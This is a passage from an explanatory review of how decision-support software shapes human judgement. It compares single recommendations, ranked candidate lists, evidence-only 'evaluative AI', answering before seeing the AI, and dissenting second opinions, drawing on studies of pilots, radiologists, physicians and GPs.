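As an invented example, suppose that the list adds 10 seconds per case and that g, the increase in the share of errors that users correct, is 20 percentage points. Each additional correction then takes about four minutes of users' time at 80% accuracy, 17 minutes at 95%, and 83 minutes at 99%. If the list also leads users of the 95% system to reject an additional 2% of its right answers, then over 1,000 cases they correct 10 more errors and reject 19 more right answers.

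Whether 17 minutes is too long to spend catching one more error depends on how much harm the error does. If each mistake by a navigation app delays a driver by three minutes, the extra time isn't worth it, and the app might as well show one route. Finding one more blood clot in a lung would be worth 17 minutes of a doctor's time, even if doctors also rejected some right answers and ordered unnecessary scans as a result.

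The formula also gives every second the same value, which is wrong in an emergency. If a patient is bleeding heavily, ten seconds of reading delays treatment, and the doctor may not have time to compare several answers properly. The case for a single recommendation is strongest in emergencies, although there is little direct evidence for it. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support for urgent trauma decisions, such as whether a patient needed a blood transfusion. Participants ranked a summary of the information, with or without a recommendation, as more effective than no AI support, but they disagreed sharply about the recommendations. The study did not compare one recommendation with several.

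## The case for showing evidence and letting the user answer first

Whether a program shows one diagnosis or three, the doctor reads its conclusions before forming any. Supporters of a third position think this order is the problem. Once "pneumonia" is on the screen, the doctor may look at the fever and the chest pain mainly to see whether they fit. These supporters think the software should either show the evidence and leave the diagnosis to the doctor, or wait until the doctor has chosen a diagnosis and then criticise it.

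In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a version of this approach called "evaluative AI". He objected to programs that recommend an answer and then explain it, because the explanation mostly supports the answer the program has already picked. In an evaluative program, the user names a hypothesis and the program shows the evidence for and against it, without recommending an answer. A doctor who suspects a clot could enter "pulmonary embolism" and see that the patient's recent long flight supports it, while a normal oxygen level counts against it. The doctor could then enter "pneumonia" and compare the two. Miller expected this to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance on the program, but his paper does not test the design on users.

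The proposal responds to automation bias, which can lead someone to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the software did not point it out (an error of omission). A program without a top answer gives the doctor nothing to follow, so it should reduce errors of commission. Errors of omission are harder to prevent this way. The doctor has to think of the clot before asking about it, and the mechanics who worked from an incomplete fault tree showed how easily people neglect unlisted causes. A designer could add a menu of hypotheses, but that would be an unranked list of candidates.

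### Thirty pilots and a storm over Texas

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, compared three designs that divided the work differently between a person and a computer. They asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute flights around bad weather. Ten pilots used each design.

With the sketching design, pilots drew a route on a weather map by clicking on navigation points, and the computer worked out the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes. The constraints design also let pilots set limits, such as no more than light turbulence, and ask for the shortest route within them. The automatic design included both tools and showed a suggested route as soon as a case began. The sketching design is the closest of the three to evaluative AI, because the computer shows the consequences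 of the pilot's own route without proposing one.

In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight east from Portland. The computer's route passed just north of the storms. Nine of the ten pilots with the constraints design took it, as did nine of the ten with the automatic design, but only two of the sketchers did. Six sketchers chose a route that stayed farther north. Because they were drawing one leg at a time, they had to zoom in on the map to decide where to turn back south. They could then see how close the shorter route came to the storm, and some wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at a finished route on the national map and thought it seemed fine. Both routes were reasonable, so the extra caution caught no error.

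Case 2 showed a drawback of leaving people to find their own answers. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, pilots could go north or south of a storm. The storm looked smaller on the southern side, but that route had headwinds. Four of the ten sketchers went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer. Three sketchers never checked the winds. Nine of the pilots with constraints and all ten with automatic suggestions went north. A computer that searches thousands of routes can find a good one that a person misses, just as a diagnostic program can list a disease that a doctor has forgotten.

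The researchers designed Case 3 to make the computer fail. Storms covered a large area between Cheyenne, Wyoming, and San Antonio, Texas, and the program treated the weather forecast as certain. Its default limits allowed no turbulence and no rain. The shortest route within those limits ran east, between two severe thunderstorms that could grow and merge, but a route to the west was better.

| Pilots, of ten in each group | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
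|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: took the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 1: worked out more than one kind of route | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 3: took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: worked out more than one kind of route | 5 | 3 | 9 |

Surprisingly, the last row shows that having alternatives did not by itself protect pilots from choosing the bad route. Of the ten pilots given automatic suggestions, nine explored another kind of route in detail, more than in either of the other groups, but four still chose the bad one.

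The comments they made aloud as they worked show what went wrong. Several plotted the western route and rejected it only because of moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the flight. They saw no other plausible option, so they went back to the eastern route the computer had suggested. They had not asked what might be wrong with that route, and they showed no sign of considering that the storms beside it might not behave as forecast. One said afterwards that he would prefer the western route to the one he had just chosen.

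Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" too shallow an explanation because these pilots did check the computer's answer against an alternative, but did not examine the two equally. Their strategy, which psychologists call elimination by aspects, was to discard an option because it failed on one point, without weighing it as a whole. A doctor given a list of candidates could do the same, dismissing the clot because neither leg is swollen and returning to pneumonia at the top of the list without asking what counts against pneumonia. A program that sets out the evidence against every hypothesis would address that mistake directly.

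People can also make the mistake without any suggestion. The one sketcher who took the eastern route chose each leg by looking at the nearest storm and never compared the whole eastern route with the western one. He too said afterwards that west was clearly better. Another sketcher avoided the danger by flying all the way around the eastern side of the storms, which used 24% more fuel than the western route.

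The numbers in Case 3 are very small. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, another report on the experiment, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, says that one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan (four pilots against one). Layton and colleagues give no significance test for that comparison. If the design made no difference and five of those 20 pilots were always going to choose the eastern route, they would split at least this unevenly by chance about 30% of the time. The difference between the groups in Case 1 is much too large to be due to chance. So the experiment is good evidence that an early suggestion changes which answer people choose, but weak evidence that it makes them choose wrong ones.

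In a later paper, *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (1997), Smith, McCoy and Layton added 27 dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. They concluded that a suggestion that comes early in a person's own thinking can affect how they assess the situation and judge the other options. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, in *Weasel*, a paper on software for military planners, report that in that work the harm from poor suggestions seemed smaller when people had explored the problem themselves before seeing the computer's solution.

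That supports letting the user go first, but the flight-planning researchers did not conclude that computers should stop offering answers. They rejected the idea that keeping the person busy is enough, since someone busy sketching a route had come up with the bad one without the computer's help. They proposed a kind of candidate list showing the best route on each side of the storm, so that pilots would have to study the weather to choose between them, but they saw a risk that pilots would fixate on the listed routes and miss a better one. They also proposed a program that warns pilots when a route passes too close to a developing storm, which is a form of criticism. According to Hayes and colleagues, the researchers had not tested showing several options or criticizing users' own plans.

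### Describing the situation or recommending an answer

Other experiments compared status displays, which describe the situation, with displays that recommend what to conclude or do. In 1990 Crocoll and Coury had people identify and engage targets in an air-defence task. The computer gave one group information about each target's status and another group a recommendation about its identity. Both kinds of help were sometimes wrong. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) reports that wrong recommendations did more damage than wrong status information.

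Sarter and Schroeder found something similar in 2001 with 27 pilots who flew simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that reported the icing, and nine had one that told them how to respond. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with either display performed worse than those with no aid, and the drop was larger when the display gave instructions.

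It isn't obvious which of these displays corresponds to a diagnosis. "Pneumonia" describes the patient's condition, as "ice on the wings" describes the plane's, and the corresponding instruction would be "give antibiotics". If so, the icing study is an argument against recommending treatments and offers little evidence about diagnoses. The air-defence study is closer to the doctor's screen, because its recommendation was about what the target was.

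Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) ran the experiment that bears most directly on candidate lists. Their participants watched a simulated battlefield, picked out the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to attack it. The software offered help in one of four forms:

| Form of help | What people saw |
|---|---|
| Information only | Possible pairings of units, with distances and other facts, unranked |
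| Full ranked list | Every possible pairing, in order of priority |
| Top three | The three best pairings |
| Single recommendation | The best pairing |

The software's advice was right either 80% or 60% of the time. When it was right, all the forms of help improved accuracy, and shorter lists helped more, with the single recommendation helping most. That fits the argument for showing one answer. When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell drastically with the full ranked list, the top three and the single recommendation, but not with the unranked information.

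This result counts against the idea that longer lists help people catch errors. The full list contained every possible pairing, so the right answer was always on it, but accuracy still dropped sharply when the software's advice was wrong. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo do not report that the longer lists made the drop smaller. People may have treated the first line as a recommendation and paid little attention to the rest.

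People who saw unranked information also had several candidates in front of them, so the damage may come more from the software's ranking than from the number of answers. It could also come from a difference in the facts shown, since Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo note that a display that ranks the options can hide the raw data. They suggest that people without a ranking keep working out for themselves how good each option is.

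The effect was stronger when the software was 80% reliable than when it was 60% reliable. People who rarely see a program fail have less reason to check it. If that pattern continues above 80%, users will catch a smaller share of the software's mistakes as it becomes more reliable.

### Answering before seeing the AI

A simpler way to protect a doctor's judgement is to leave the program's answer as it is but show it later. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company that was considering using the AI tool. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers along with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could revise. The AI, an image classifier, showed a confidence level for every finding and put a red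 flag beside those at 60% or more.

Radiologists who answered first were less influenced by the AI's flags. They reported a flagged finding 65% of the time, compared with 71% for those who saw the AI's answers from the start. The researchers also compared findings just below and just above the 60% cut-off for flagging, since a finding rated at 59% hardly differs from one rated at 61% except for the flag. At the cut-off, the rate at which radiologists reported a finding jumped by 24 percentage points among those who saw the AI's answers immediately and by 11 among those who answered first.

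But answering first reduced the AI's influence when it was right as well as when it was wrong. On the findings that experts seldom disagree about, radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, against 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, against 96%. Answering first therefore gained 4 percentage points in the first case and lost 2 in the second. Because the AI was right on about 94% of all findings, the break-even rule required the gain to be nearly 16 times the loss if both kinds of error did equal harm, and it was only twice the loss. Answering first would have been worthwhile only if leaving an AI error in place did at least about eight times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. Over all the findings, radiologists who answered first were right 90% of the time and the others 91%, but the study was too small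 to establish a difference of that size.

The radiologists who answered first also barely used the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing its results, and when their first answer disagreed with it, they revised about one time in 20. They avoided its errors mostly because they ignored it, and they rated it as less useful. The AI on its own was more accurate than either group, so they lost accuracy by ignoring it.

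Answering first did not take noticeably longer. The median time per X-ray was 139 seconds, compared with 152 for those who saw the AI immediately, and the averages were almost identical. Radiologists' times varied so much, from about one minute to over six, that the study could have missed a real difference. One drawback was that radiologists who answered first were less likely to want a colleague's view when they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged. They wanted one in 6% of these cases, compared with 11% for those who had seen the AI's answers from the start. Committing to an answer may have made them less inclined to treat the disagreement as a reason to check.

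Fogliato and colleagues mention three earlier experiments with laypeople. Answering first reduced reliance on wrong advice in one, slightly improved accuracy in another and made no difference in the third.

### Convincing evidence for a wrong answer

Evidence can mislead people too. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave each of 46 physicians 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a single answer from CORA, a program the researchers built around the language model Llama-4 Scout, along with passages it cited from clinical guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the program's answer, then kept or changed their own.

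These physicians were much more willing to change their answers than the radiologists were, so answering first does not always make people stubborn. When they were wrong and the program was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 answers changing from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. The passages may have given them a reason to change their minds, which a red flag does not, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

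The trouble appears when the results are divided by whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported the program's answer.

| Who was right at first | What the physician did | A citation seemed to support the program | None seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | Switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician only | Kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

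When the program was wrong and its citations seemed irrelevant, physicians almost always kept their own correct answer, but when a citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they gave up the correct one in 15 of 23 cases. A passage can seem to support a wrong answer because it discusses the right disease or drug, even though it doesn't establish the point in question. Physicians did not reliably notice the difference.

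This is an association based on only 25 cases without apparent support and 23 with it. The researchers recorded physicians' ratings of the citations but did not vary the citations' quality, and physicians gave the ratings after seeing the program's answer. A physician already persuaded by the answer may have rated its citations more generously, in which case the change of mind would have caused the rating. Feeling unsure about a question could also have led a physician both to rate the citations generously and to switch answers.

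When a citation seemed to support the advice, the physicians could hardly tell right advice from wrong. Their d′, the signal detection measure of that ability, was about 0.3, compared with about 1.0 when no citation seemed supportive. Their threshold for accepting advice changed even more. They accepted most of both the right and the wrong advice when it seemed supported, and rejected most of both when it didn't.

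Trusting a supported answer was still reasonable. On questions where most of the physicians who rated the citations found at least one supportive, the program was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% on the others. The table covers 219 cases in which either the physician or the program was right at first, but not both. The physicians ended up right in 141. They would have been right in 171 if they had always followed the program, and in 48 if they had never followed it. Even when a citation seemed supportive, they rejected 28 right answers and accepted 15 wrong ones. The program's citations may have made its errors harder to catch, but physicians made more errors by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones.

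The study counts against the assumption that people will recognize a wrong answer if the software shows them its evidence. It counts less against Miller's proposal, because CORA recommended an answer and cited only passages it had used to reach that answer. An evaluative program would also show the evidence against that answer and the evidence for the physician's own. Evidence may also help more on problems where a reader can check the reasoning, such as Cohen and colleagues' law school questions, than on visual puzzles like theirs.

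Chanda and colleagues call for an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them, or merely share their topic, or with no passages. Adding a group that reads the passages without a recommended answer would also test evaluative AI.

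## Whether disagreement helps people tell right advice from wrong

Suppose one program suggests pneumonia and another suggests a pulmonary embolism. The doctor knows that at least one of them is wrong. People who favour showing alternatives expect the doctor to go back to the patient's findings, while those who favour a single recommendation expect the doctor to doubt the first program whether or not it is right.

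Most experiments on disagreement between pieces of advice use questions with only two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive or negative, so a second opinion cannot supply an answer the user had missed. It can only give the user a reason to trust or doubt the first opinion. These experiments therefore test how disagreement affects people's judgement, separately from the benefit of seeing an answer they had not considered.

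### When a dissent is a useful warning

A second adviser's disagreement helps people find errors only if it occurs more often when the first answer is wrong than when it is right. Whether it does depends on how accurate the second adviser is. Disagreement reveals fewer errors when both advisers make the same mistakes, which may happen because they learned from the same data or because some questions are hard for everyone.

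Suppose that two advisers are each right on 80 of 100 two-way questions. In the first column of the table, their errors are independent. In the second, the second adviser repeats 15 of the first one's 20 mistakes. (The numbers are invented.)

| In 100 cases | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| First adviser right, second disagrees | 16 | 5 |
| First adviser wrong, second disagrees | 16 | 5 |
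| First adviser right, second agrees | 64 | 75 |
| First adviser wrong, second agrees | 4 | 15 |
| Chance that the first is right if they agree | 94% | 83% |

The independent adviser disputes 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, so its disagreement is a useful warning. The adviser with shared errors disputes only 25% of the wrong answers, and its agreement raises the chance that the first answer is right only from 80% to 83%.

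In both columns, the first adviser is right in half of the disputed cases. This is always true when two advisers are equally accurate and there are only two possible answers. A user who always sided with the second adviser would therefore still be right 80% of the time. Any improvement has to come from the user's own judgement of the disputed cases. A user who judged them all correctly would reach 96% accuracy with independent errors, but only 85% with shared ones.

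### Second opinions on film reviews

In the first of their three experiments, Lu and colleagues had 428 online workers judge the same 20 film reviews with help from a model that was right on 15. The researchers had already collected unaided answers from 34 other workers, or "peers", and picked three sets of three peers based on how often they agreed with the model. One group of participants saw only the model's answer. The other groups also saw a peer's answer to every review, which matched the model's about 77%, 51% or 30% of the time, depending on the group.

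All three kinds of second opinion reduced over-reliance by 0.26 to 0.44 standard deviations (Cohen's d), but increased under-reliance by 0.14 to 0.22. Both effects were larger when the peers disagreed with the model more. Accuracy did not change significantly, and people took longer to decide when their peers agreed with the model half the time or less.

With the peers who agreed most, people followed the model's wrong answers 12 percentage points less often but rejected its right answers 6 points more often. At 75% accuracy, the first change must be three times as large as the second to break even, but it was only twice as large.

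The peers' answers help explain why the second opinions did not raise accuracy. Lu and colleagues report how often each set of opinions agreed with the model when the model was right and when it was wrong. The peers' accuracy can be calculated from these rates.

| Peers' agreement with the model | Disputed its right answers | Disputed its wrong answers | Peers' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18% | 40% | 72% |
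| Medium | 49% | 53% | 52% |
| Low | 69% | 73% | 42% |

Disagreement from the medium or low set was almost useless as a warning, because those peers disputed the model's right and wrong answers about equally often. Disagreement from the high set was a better warning, but those peers shared many of the model's errors. They were right on 82% of the reviews that the model got right and on only 40% of those it got wrong.

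Participants did not respond to this difference in quality. In Lu and colleagues' statistical model, a dissent from the high set cut the odds that someone would follow the AI to about 30% of their usual level when the AI was right and 32% when it was wrong. Dissents from the low set, whose members did worse than a coin toss, cut the odds to 39% and 25%. Agreement from a peer did not make people follow the AI more. The researchers suggest that people judged the AI's quality by the overall amount of disagreement and trusted it less in general, without working out which answers were wrong.

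Careful readers might do better. The reviews were 280 to 300 words long, but participants spent only about five to eight seconds on each, too little time to read them properly. A dissenting answer is unlikely to make people recheck the evidence if they are trying to finish quickly.

In the second experiment, 516 people judged the same reviews. Lu and colleagues told some that the second opinion came from another worker and others that it came from a different AI model, although all the opinions came from the same human peers. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, over-reliance fell in three, and accuracy was significantly lower in two. The label made no significant difference, but the actual source might, because two AI models could share more errors with each other than a model shares with a person.

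### Asking for a second opinion

Dissenting answers do harm when the model is right, so it might help to show them only when the user is unsure. In the third experiment, Lu and colleagues gave some of their 336 participants a button for requesting a peer's answer. People with the button rejected significantly more of the model's right answers than people without it. Over-reliance and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

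The 31 people who asked the high-agreement peers at least once followed 47% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 61% for similar people without the button, and did not reject significantly more of its right answers. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the people without the button, but this difference could be due to chance. The 44 people who asked low-agreement peers also followed fewer wrong answers, but they rejected more right ones.

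This is weaker evidence than the comparison of everyone with and without the button. The researchers assigned the button at random, but participants chose whether to press it, and only about a third ever did. Those who pressed it had less education and knew less about programming than those who never did. The researchers tried to correct for such differences by matching each person who pressed it with someone in the control group who had a similar background and a similar score on a short reasoning test.

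Matching cannot correct for traits nobody measured. People who ask for another opinion may already be more suspicious of the model, and might have rejected more of its errors without help. The control group probably included such people too, but the researchers could not identify them because that group had no button for requesting another opinion. With only 31 pairs, the study could also easily have missed a moderate rise in under-reliance.

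Lu and colleagues suspect that asking for a second opinion helps because people do so more often when the model is wrong. The difference was small. In the high-agreement group, participants who asked at least once did so on 51% of the reviews the model got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

### A second model that argues back

Users who are told only that there is disagreement have nothing to examine except the original case. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) also gave users an argument for the opposing answer. They asked 178 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had seen only the hotel's name and website. Everyone saw a model's answers for the same 20 reviews, and 8 of those answers were wrong. One group also saw the words that supported each answer highlighted in the review. Another group saw those highlights and then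 a second model's opposite answer, with its own supporting words highlighted.

People who saw both models' arguments followed significantly fewer of the first model's wrong answers than people who saw only the first model's argument. They also followed fewer than people who saw the first model's evidence for both sides, so the extra reading alone is less likely to explain the effect. Trust in the AI was lowest among people who saw both models' arguments. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

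Reingold and colleagues take the steady accuracy as a sign that people had not just become more likely to reject right answers. But the first model was right on only 12 of the 20 reviews, so rejecting its right answers more often would lower accuracy relatively little. If people followed 15 percentage points fewer of its wrong answers and rejected 10 points more of its right ones, accuracy would stay the same. The result is therefore compatible with people doubting the model's answers more in general, whether right or wrong.

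The task was also unusually hard because the researchers used only reviews on which the two models disagreed. Participants saw a dissent every time, so its presence could not help them tell which answers were wrong. They could only compare the arguments, and a few highlighted words are weak evidence of whether a reviewer stayed at a hotel.

In normal use, the disagreement would have been more informative. On the full set of 320 test reviews, a second model trained in the ordinary way disagreed with the first on about 9%. It gave the right answer for 40% of the first model's 38 errors. The first model was therefore wrong in just over half of the disputed cases, compared with 12% of all cases. But both models made the other 23 or so errors, so users would have seen no disagreement there. On another task, predicting income from census data, similar second models gave the right answer for only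 14% to 22% of the first model's errors.

Reingold and colleagues also developed ways to train a model to disagree with almost any chosen answer. This could make people consider the opposite, which the older psychology experiments found useful. But if software can disagree with nearly every answer, its disagreement is no longer a sign that the answer is wrong.

### When AI advisers conflict

A split panel of AI advisers shows people a majority answer as well as a dissenting one. Tsuchiya and Baba used panels of three advisers, which were sometimes unanimous and sometimes split two to one. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the panel's, so the researchers could record how often people who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer.

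| How often people switched to the majority's answer | All three agreed, majority right | All three agreed, majority wrong | One dissented, majority right | One dissented, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 79% | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 58% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 68% | 37% | 35% |

When one answer on a panel disagreed with the rest, people switched to the majority's answer about half as often. This helped people who had started with the right answer keep it, but it also kept many others from correcting a wrong one. With or without a dissenting answer, people switched to a wrong majority answer almost as often as to a right one. On two tasks, they switched slightly more often when a unanimous panel was wrong than when it was right.

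These comparisons are not randomised, and the cases that divide a panel may also be harder for people. Unanimous panels were right more often, so it made sense to follow them more. With panels of five, people's accuracy improved on every task after they saw a four-to-one split, but did not improve significantly on any task after they saw a three-to-two split.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agreement between a model's verdicts doesn't indicate whether its advice is right. In the study, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. The model assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the other two. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether the other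 two agreed or conflicted.

When the partial verdicts agreed, showing them led people to follow more of the right advice (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but reject less of the wrong advice (25.0%, down from 37.5%). Accuracy still rose by 3.8 percentage points because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice. With either display, people were poor at telling right advice from wrong (d′ was about 0.2).

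When the partial verdicts conflicted, people rejected about 46% of the wrong advice whether or not they could see the conflict. Ignoring the conflict was reasonable here, since it did not predict errors. But people were wrong to treat agreement as confirmation, because all the verdicts came from one model, which could apply the same false assumption to the photographs and the specifications.

The film-review experiments found the reverse pattern, in which dissent reduced reliance and agreement did not increase it. One possible reason is that the car software's combined verdict always matched one of the partial verdicts, so when those disagreed, participants may have assumed that the conflict had already been resolved. Mishra and colleagues offer other explanations: nothing on the screen presented conflict as a warning, and the photograph-based verdict tended to be that the price was reasonable,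 so its disagreement may have seemed less meaningful. The finding on missed errors rests on only eight cars with wrong advice in each set.

### Who settles the disagreement

If a doctor makes a diagnosis before seeing the software's, the software's answer is a second opinion. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance*, combined results from more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their first answer 72% of the time. Average accuracy rose by a few percentage points overall, and it also rose in two settings where the AI was less accurate than the clinicians. A less accurate AI may therefore help if its mistakes differ from the clinicians', although some of the gain could have come from the clinicians looking at the case twice.

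When a person and an AI disagree, that person may not be the best judge of who is right. Berger and colleagues examined an arrangement in which a person and an AI answer separately, and a second person breaks the tie without seeing either answer. Across their ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing the AI's advice to the first person. The tie-breakers tended to agree with the AI when it was right, while people who had already answered were reluctant to change their minds. The tie-breakers were worse at rejecting wrong AI answers, because people and the AI often made similar errors, but the AI's wrong answers were less common than its right ones.

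Agreement can be stronger evidence when there are more than two possible answers, because two mistaken advisers may choose different wrong ones. If each question had ten equally tempting wrong answers, the independent advisers in the first table would agree on a wrong answer about once in 250 cases, instead of once in 25. Advisers with shared errors lose much of this advantage because they tend to pick the same wrong answer.

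Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied this in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players. Each team gave its own answer, then saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AI teammates built on models from 2024 and 2025. When both AIs gave the same right answer, teams switched to an AI's answer 82% of the time. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one was right. If an AI repeated the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt an available right answer in 64.5% of cases.

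Even so, the teams finished with 81.7% of their answers right, up from 42.8% before they saw the AIs' suggestions. When the two AIs disagreed, teams also got better at choosing between them, picking the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% by the later rounds. The AIs' confidence scores were little help, since players' decisions based on them were right only 52% of the time. By contrast, Xu and colleagues found that showing the two likeliest answers from a single model brought no meaningful gain on questions where its top answer was wrong.

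The tournament had no randomised comparison with a single AI, and some of the improvement may have come from changes in the question themes and AI teammates between rounds. But the players could see when the AIs were right or wrong, and they used that record to choose their teammates. Doctors have fewer chances to learn which program to trust, because they may not find out for weeks whether a diagnosis was right.

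## Whether professionals find the right answer in a list

Doctors can choose the wrong diagnosis even when the right one is on the list. They may overlook it, or accept a wrong one that fits well enough because they think something on the list must be right. Sometimes the right diagnosis isn't listed. Better software can add a missing diagnosis, but it can't by itself prevent the other two errors.

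As before, C is the coverage of the list. Let s be the share of cases in which users choose the right answer when the list contains it, and u the share in which they find it unaided when the list does not. Then

accuracy = Cs + (1 − C)u

Testing software without users measures only C. To measure s, researchers have to watch people use the list.

### Suggestions before and after the doctor decides

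In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (2014), Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues asked 297 general practitioners (GPs) in England to diagnose nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. One patient had a pulmonary embolism that could be mistaken for a chest infection. For each patient, GPs read a short introduction, asked for whatever history, examination findings and test results they wanted, and then gave one diagnosis.

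A third of the GPs had no help. Another third saw a list of possible diagnoses before they asked any questions. The list averaged 17 entries, always included the correct diagnosis, and stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. The remaining GPs gave a diagnosis first and then saw a list of the conditions that they had not yet gathered enough information to rule out. They could then ask more questions and change their diagnosis.

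GPs were right 69% of the time when they saw the list early, 65% when they saw it late, and 63% when they saw no list. Only the early list did significantly better than no list. The 4-point gap between early and late could be due to chance, so the trial supports giving suggestions early but is weaker evidence against giving them late.

Every early list contained the right diagnosis, so C was 100% and s was 69%. The GPs overlooked or rejected the right answer in 31% of cases, even though they had to keep the list on screen and confirm that they had read it. The list could have prevented all the errors that unaided GPs make, but it prevented about a sixth of them. That still meant one more right diagnosis for every 17 patients, with no detectable increase in the time GPs took or the number of questions they asked.

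Kostopoulou and colleagues expected early suggestions to work because doctors think of a few diagnoses within seconds of meeting a patient, and those first ideas guide what they ask. The GPs with the early list may have asked different questions, but the analysis covered only the number of questions and the time taken. The cases also favoured the list, because in all nine a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms, which is when a reminder is most likely to help.

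Lists in ordinary use sometimes omit the right answer. Suppose that GPs then find it only 40% of the time, because the list has drawn their attention elsewhere. (That figure is invented.) With s at 69%, the list beats the unaided 63% only if its coverage is above

(63 − 40) / (69 − 40) = 79%

Below that level, GPs would do better with no list.

A later experiment, reported by Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017) in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, used actors as patients. Each of 34 London GPs saw six actors while using their usual records system and six others while using a version that listed possible diagnoses as soon as the GP entered the reason for the visit. The GPs diagnosed 49.5% of cases correctly without the list and 58.3% with it. Consultations averaged 14.4 minutes with the list and 13.7 without it, which was not a significant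 difference. The GPs also felt more certain with the list (8.0 out of 10, compared with 7.6), although they were still wrong in more than 40% of cases.

The GPs always used the list in their second session, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The researchers found no significant trend in the GPs' accuracy from one patient to the next within a session. But the estimated odds of a right diagnosis rose by about 10% with each patient in the first session. If that rise was real and continued, it would multiply the odds by almost 1.8 over six patients, more than the factor of 1.4 that the researchers attribute to the list.

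### When a late list does better

Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021) compared the two timings directly in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late* and got a different result. They tested Isabel, a commercial program that turns a few typed symptoms into a list of possible diagnoses. In Canada, 190 medical students, residents (doctors in specialist training) and practising physicians worked through 16 written cases. For each case, they wrote their own list of possible diagnoses and revised it twice. One group used Isabel when they knew only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and the other used it after reading the whole case.

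| Lists that included the right diagnosis | Isabel used early | Isabel used late |
|---|---|---|
| Main complaint only | 12% | 11% |
| Main complaint, then Isabel | 19% | – |
| Full case | 25% | 21% |
| Full case, then Isabel | – | 30% |

People with the full case and no software achieved 21%, as the right-hand column shows. Compared with that, early use of Isabel added about 4 percentage points and late use added 9. The difference between the final lists, 25% with early use and 30% with late use, was significant.

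Differences between the tasks could explain why the late list did well here but not with the GPs. Sibbald and colleagues' participants could add one of Isabel's suggestions to their list without dropping a diagnosis. A GP who had already named a diagnosis had to abandon it to accept a suggestion, and the veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing an AI's findings rarely changed their answers. The GPs also chose what to ask, so an early list could shape what they learned about the patient, while everyone in the Canadian experiment eventually read the same case. People who used Isabel early also had little information to enter, so its suggestions were probably less relevant.

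It is easier for a doctor to list the right diagnosis than to choose it as the final answer. Early use of Isabel lengthened people's lists from 5.6 diagnoses to 8.0, and a longer list is more likely to include the right one by chance. Sibbald and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a score that depended on the right diagnosis's position in the list. Even so, 70% of the final lists in the more successful group omitted the right diagnosis, although Isabel's database contained it for every case.

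Students gained more than practising physicians did. Using Isabel late doubled the students' rate from 13% to 26%, but raised the physicians' rate only from 25% to 30%. Students using Isabel therefore did about as well as physicians who had only read the case.

### The same software with real patients

Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, tested Isabel in four Swiss emergency departments. The 1,204 patients had abdominal pain, fainting, an unexplained fever or vague symptoms such as weakness. Each department alternated between periods with and without Isabel. When Isabel was in use, a resident took a history, examined the patient, typed in the findings and read the suggestions before ordering further tests.

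To find possible diagnostic errors, the researchers counted patients who died or needed unplanned care within 14 days, whose diagnosis changed in that time, or who moved unexpectedly from a ward to intensive care within a day of arriving. The share was 18% both with and without Isabel.

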